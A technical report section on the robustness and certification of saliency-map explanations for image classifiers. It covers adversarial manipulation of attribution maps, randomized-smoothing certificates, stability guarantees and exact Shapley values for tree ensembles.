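Replacing RISE saves more time than training takes, even within a single small experiment. Replacing the plain gradient for speed makes sense only for a service that explains an enormous number of images. The figure of 175,000 is rough because both times are only a few milliseconds. Training took between 700 and 980 seconds for the four networks. Using one masked image per photograph instead of six cut training to 252 seconds for the ResNet50, but clearly lowered its score on the curves.

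AHA takes much longer to train, about 4.5 hours on four RTX 6000 cards. Most of the difference again comes from the number of passes. Ra-NEM goes through 10,000 photographs ten times with six masked versions of each, which makes 600,000 altered images. AHA goes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs once, with 16 points on each of the two curves, which makes about 41 million.

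Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA, including its training time, becomes faster than MDA after about 1,200 maps, TIS after 14,000 and ViT-CX, another removal method for transformers, after 19,000. For the 50,000 photographs in their test set, MDA would need almost eight days on one card, while AHA needs 4.5 hours to train and 13 minutes to produce the maps.

These break-even points are based on elapsed training time, regardless of how many cards are used. For someone who pays by the card-hour, they are about four times higher, at roughly 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000 maps. AHA would need about 69,000 maps to break even with Integrated Gradients, even when only elapsed time is counted. It never saves time compared with LeGrad, which is faster per map and needs no training, so the reason to choose AHA over LeGrad has to be the quality of its maps.

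Training with 8 points per curve instead of 16 takes about 2 hours and roughly halves the break-even points, with a small loss of quality. Refining each map with three gradient steps raises the time per map to 0.547 seconds, more than twice that of Integrated Gradients, so the refined version can't save time compared with that method, no matter how many maps it produces.

An attribution method that relies on training must be trained again whenever the target model changes. A hospital that keeps one classifier for years can spread the training time over every scan it reads. A developer who retrains a model every week can spread it over only a week's worth of maps, and may do better with a method that needs no training and only a few gradients per image.

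## What can be proved about an attribution

A deletion curve evaluates a saliency map only on the changes someone tried. A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every change of a stated kind, or with a stated probability. Researchers have proved such bounds for how stable a map is and how robust a selection of features is. It is harder to prove that the scores reflect what the network computed.

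### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The predicted classes stayed the same, but the maps changed drastically. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it. Even random noise that moved every colour value up or down by 8 of its 255 levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in place. Of the three methods tested, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

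In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) could choose the new map. They altered a photograph of a dog to give it the map of a cat. The manipulation worked for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, and typically changed the network's output by about 0.001.

Both results required access to the network's internals, but *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) altered maps in a single step using only the model's predictions and explanations. It measures the change in a map as the total size of the changes in its scores divided by the total size of the original scores, so two maps of equal size that don't overlap differ by 200%. In one setting on a vision transformer, maps from DeepLIFT SHAP changed by 106% while the model's confidence moved by 1.9 percentage points. Random noise of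 the same nominal strength changed the maps by only 52%, but stronger noise changed them by 105% and moved the confidence by 1.7 points. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the maps' sensitivity to almost any disturbance.

A saliency map can be unstable and still be correct. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ returns 1 at both $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$, but its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Each gradient is correct where it was computed. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results and say the instability comes from the network.

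*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that stability tests compare only inputs with similar logits, so that a network's fragility isn't counted against the attribution method. In one of the paper's examples, slight noise changed the predicted class about half the time. The rule would exclude such cases. It would not exclude the example with the maximum, because two equal outputs can depend on different features.

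Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a bound. It applies to networks that use softplus, a ReLU with a rounded corner, and to inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output. If $h$ is the direction of the gradient, then under mild conditions

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the corner is. A true ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the bound rules nothing out. Computing the maps with $\beta$ near 1 largely undid the manipulations and took only one forward and one backward pass. But those maps describe a rounded version of the network, and the bound gives no number for a particular photograph unless someone knows $C$.

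### A vote for each pixel

Randomised smoothing avoids $C$ by combining the results from many noisy copies of the input. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the maps of these copies and bound the cosine similarity between the averages before and after a small change to the image. If the original average has length $\|h\|$ and can change by at most $A$, their bound is $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + A^2}$. This assumes the worst change is at right angles to the original average, but a change of the same size that points slightly backwards turns it further. For $\|h\| = 1$ and $A = 0.5$, their formula gives 0.894, while the minimum in the problem they set out to solve is 0.866. The certificate is a single number for the whole image, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular patch is reliable.

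Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They add random noise to the photograph 100 times and compute a map for each noisy copy. In each map, they label a pixel "important" if its score is in the top $K$% and "unimportant" otherwise, and they count how often each pixel gets each label. A pixel gets a certificate only if its more common label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, usually 75%; otherwise the method abstains.

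Noisy copies of a slightly changed image are much like noisy copies of the original, so the probability of a label can't fall suddenly. Suppose that a label has probability $p$ at the original image and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. After a change of length $\|\delta\|$, its probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

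where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since a certified pixel has $p > \tau$, its majority label can't change within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10.

For example, suppose the method is applied to the maximum function, and the feature with the higher score counts as important. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the first feature is larger in only 52% of noisy copies, so the method abstains. At $(1.00, 0.80)$, it is larger in 83%, which is enough for a certificate.

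The certificate guarantees that the majority label stays the same within the radius, but not that its support stays at 75%. At the edge of the radius, support may drop to just over half, so repeating the procedure on the changed image may produce an abstention instead of the same label.

### How many votes a certificate needs

Nobody knows the true probability of a label, so it has to be estimated from the 100 maps. Anani and colleagues use the sampling procedure from Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, which was designed for networks that label every pixel of a scene. A separate batch of noisy copies first suggests the likely label for each pixel. The main batch then tests the hypothesis that this label's probability is at most $\tau$. If the label appears $k$ times in $n$ copies, the $p$-value is

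$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \tau^j (1-\tau)^{n-j}.$$

For a single pixel, with $\tau = 0.75$ and an allowed error of 0.1%, the label has to appear in at least 89 of 100 copies. But a photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the 0.1% has to cover a mistake on any of them. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the allowed error by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 96 copies. The Holm correction, which Fischer and colleagues recommend, starts with the same requirement and relaxes it as more pixels pass.

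A larger radius requires either more noise, which makes most maps less stable, or a higher threshold. As the threshold rises, 100 copies soon become too few. With $\tau = 0.95$, a label that appears in all 100 copies has a $p$-value of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.006, which is too high to certify even one pixel. This is why Anani and colleagues found that every method's certified share fell to zero at that threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, even a unanimous label would need 346 copies.

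Each copy needs its own map. With Integrated Gradients at 50 steps, the main batch of 100 copies takes 5,000 gradients.

The radius of 0.10 is also very small. It limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly over the image could move each one by only about a fifteenth of a brightness level. The random noise of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used is about 120 times as large. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the changes that motivated certificates, although it does cover a change of about 25 levels in a single colour value.

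### Which maps earn certificates

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They did not test relevance propagation and one other method on the transformer. For maps computed at the pixels, RISE had the highest certified share on ResNet-18, followed by relevance propagation. The share was close to zero for the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. All methods did better when they computed coarse maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them.

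The certified share depends on $K$ and can be misleading when $K$ is small. Suppose a method assigns new random scores every time and $K$ is 10%. Each pixel has a 90% chance of being labelled unimportant, which is above the threshold, so with enough noisy copies the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. At $K = 30\%$, the chance is 70% and the procedure would certify none. Anani and colleagues used 30% for their comparison across all five networks, so random scores wouldn't have done well there.

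They also measured whether the pixels certified as important fell in the right cell of a four-picture grid. RISE and relevance propagation best balanced accuracy on this test with the share of pixels certified. On some networks, gradient methods located the right cell well but had almost no certified pixels, so their good score is based on a tiny part of the map.

### How often the prediction survives

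Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a selection of features instead of a map. They keep the 25% of features with the highest scores, set the rest to zero, and record the network's prediction. Then they restore some of the missing features and check whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, a vision transformer correctly classified a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME had selected, but predicted "coral reef" when they restored three more patches.

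A selection is hard-stable at radius $r$ if restoring any $r$ or fewer features never changes the prediction. Checking this directly soon takes too many passes as $r$ grows. If the selection keeps 49 of an image's 196 patches, 147 are left to restore. There are 10,879 ways to restore up to two of them, and more than half a million ways to restore up to three.

Soft stability asks how often the prediction survives. If $\alpha$ is the selection and $\alpha'$ is drawn at random, with equal probability, from all the selections that add up to $r$ features to it, the stability rate is

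$$\tau_r = \Pr\left[ f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same prediction} \right],$$

where $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with everything outside the selection set to zero. To estimate this rate, one draws $N$ random selections and calculates the share $\hat\tau_r$ for which the prediction survives.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws needed. For the average of $N$ independent results that each lie between 0 and 1, it states that

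$$\Pr\left[ |\hat\tau_r - \tau_r| \ge \varepsilon \right] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

We want the right side to be at most $\delta$, the allowed chance of a larger error. Taking logarithms and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which matches the theorem in the paper. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1, and $N$ is $\ln 20 / 0.02 = 149.8$, so 150 draws are enough. If the prediction survives in 120 of them, the true rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 with at least 90% confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 600 draws.

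The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula because each draw produces only a yes or a no. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Each draw still requires a forward pass, which takes longer in a larger model. The guarantee covers only one input and one radius. For the guarantees at five radii to hold together with 90% confidence, each needs 98% confidence, which takes 231 draws per radius.

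If the prediction stays the same in every draw, fewer draws are enough for a weaker statement. After 22 draws with no change, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the possible additions change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, although some additions may still change the prediction.

### Results on images and text

Jin and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA (another gradient method) and random selection on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat random selection. On RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the methods were hard to tell apart.

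When every allowed selection is equally likely, most draws at radius 100 restore about 74 of the 147 missing patches, because there are far more ways to choose half the patches than nearly all of them. Increasing the radius from 100 to 147 would therefore hardly change the rate. At small radii, however, almost every draw restores the maximum number allowed.

An earlier certificate, MuS, guarantees hard stability for a smoothed classifier that averages its predictions over copies of the input with randomly dropped features. If each feature stays with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ restored features, or two when $\lambda$ is 0.25. Dropping that many features also makes the classifier less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy. But the explanation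 then describes the smoothed classifier, and stability alone is no reason to prefer that classifier, since at $\lambda = 0$ it is perfectly stable only because it gives the same answer to every input.

### What stability leaves unproved

A map that gives the same scores to every image is also perfectly stable. The same pixels are in its top 30% in every noisy copy, so all 100 votes agree and every pixel gets a certificate. But the map explains nothing, because it would be the same for any image and any network, even one with random weights. Anani and colleagues observed something close to this at the last layer of their convolutional networks, where the gradient and guided backpropagation produced an almost constant grid pattern. These maps had the highest shares of certified pixels but located the right cell no better than chance.

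Stability of the prediction doesn't prove that the selected features are sufficient. The stability rate compares predictions made after adding features with the prediction made from the selection alone, which may differ from the prediction for the full image. If a map for "dog" selects only grass and the network answers "lawn", it may still answer "lawn" after many features are added. One more forward pass, on the full image, reveals the mismatch.

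Even sufficient features may leave out much of the computation. In the film review where either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive rating, selecting "superb" alone is sufficient. The rating stays positive whichever other words are added, so the stability rate is exactly 1. But the selection omits "moving", which is the other half of the model's rule.

By contrast, the gradient of the maximum function is correct at each point but unstable near a tie. A useless map can therefore be certified as stable when a faithful one cannot.

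### Exact scores for tree ensembles

Some models are simple enough for their attribution scores to be computed exactly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above 50,000, and each path ends in a leaf with a value. An ensemble adds up the values from many trees. Exact Shapley values usually take too many evaluations to compute, but the structure of a tree removes the need to try every subset of features.

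Consider one leaf with value $v$ and the conditions on the path to it. Let $a$ be the number of features for which only the input meets the leaf's conditions, and $b$ the number for which only the reference input does. Mixtures of the two inputs reach the leaf only if they take all $a$ features from the input and all $b$ from the reference input. If we switch the features from the reference input to the real one in random order, one of the $a$ features opens the path only if it comes after the other $a - 1$ and before all $b$. Its score from this leaf is therefore

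$$v\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Each of the $b$ features closes the path in the reverse situation and gets

$$-v\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

A feature gets zero attribution from a leaf if both inputs meet the leaf's conditions on that feature. If neither input meets the conditions on some feature, the leaf contributes nothing to any feature. Adding the results over all leaves gives the exact Shapley values. This takes one calculation per leaf, or 16,000 for an ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each, whereas 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

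Suppose a tree returns 1 if income is above 50,000 and debt is below 10,000, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who meets both conditions and a reference applicant who meets neither, each feature gets an attribution of ½. If the reference applicant meets only the income condition, debt gets 1 and income gets 0. The choice of reference input therefore matters even though both answers are exact. TreeSHAP, the standard software for this task, can also fill in missing features using the proportions of training examples that took each branch, which may give a third answer.

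Exact scores can also be unstable, since an applicant whose income falls from 50,001 to 49,999 gets a different explanation. Like other complete scores, they don't predict the effect of a further change. For example, income gets ½ in the first comparison, although a higher income would change nothing.

### Certifying explanations over a range of conditions

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proposed certifying a model for a whole range of operating conditions. They describe the conditions by four kinds of stress: data that drift away from the training data, scarce data, contaminated data and limited computing resources. Their "competence envelope" is the set of conditions $\omega$ under which

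$$C(\omega) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad F(\omega) \ge 1 - \beta,$$

where $C$ measures the reliability of the predictions, $F$ measures the fidelity of the explanation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the tolerances.

They prove that such a region exists around normal conditions, assuming that $C$ and $F$ change continuously and that the prediction guarantee is valid. That guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. It normally requires new data to resemble the calibration data. If more stress never improves either measure, the boundary in each direction is the point where one of them first fails. This description would not hold if a measure dipped and then recovered.

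$F$ measures how far the model's profile of sensitivities has moved from a reference profile, so it is narrower than faithfulness as this report uses the word. A horse classifier that has relied on a source tag from the start could keep a perfect $F$.

The main theorem concerns two models that cannot be distinguished by testing their predictions on the certification data. Take $f(x, v) = x$ and $f'(x, v) = x + Wv$, where $v$ is a feature that is always 0 in the certification data, such as a tag that none of the test pictures carries. The models have the same accuracy, confidence and coverage on these data, but $f'$ makes wrong predictions once the tag appears. The gradient with respect to $v$ differs between the models, since it is 0 for $f$ and $W$ for $f'$. Integrated Gradients with a reference value of 0 would not reveal the difference, because $v$ doesn't change along the path and so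 scores 0 in both models.

The gradient can also miss such a feature. For $f''(x, v) = x + Wv^2$, the gradient for $v$ is 0 whenever $v$ is 0, so $f''$ matches the harmless model in both its predictions and its gradients on the certification data. Its predictions still go wrong when $v$ becomes 1. More generally, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone who trains a model can freely choose its derivatives in directions that lead away from the data without changing its outputs on the data. They can therefore manipulate the model's gradient maps.

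Shakhovska and colleagues report that a monitor using only unlabelled inputs predicted errors on texts about climate up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Declining to answer when the monitor raised an alarm cut errors by 28%. This is evidence that changes in the inputs can be used to predict errors, but it doesn't test whether the explanations were faithful.

They also conclude that outsiders can't certify a closed model against hidden features of this kind before it is deployed, because they can't read its weights or gradients. This follows only if the outsiders are limited to the certification data. A tester who can submit any input could set $v$ to 1 and look at the answer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by pasting the source tag onto a Ferrari, though it is hard to know which feature to try.
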